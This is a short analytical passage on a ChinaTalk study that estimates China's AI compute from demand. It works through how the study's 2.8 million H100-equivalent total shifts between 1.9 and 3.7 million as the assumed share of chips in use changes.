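ChinaTalk's study estimates China's compute from demand rather than from wafers. Its minimum for the whole country is 558,000 H100e, including a training cluster of about 128,000. To allow for idle and reserve chips, it assumes that 20% of the total is in use, which gives 2.8 million. The close match with the supply-side count depends on that 20%, which comes from conversations and from the range that others have proposed. At 15% the total would be 3.7 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The study is good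 evidence that China has a few million H100e, but it can't confirm a loss of half a million in one year.
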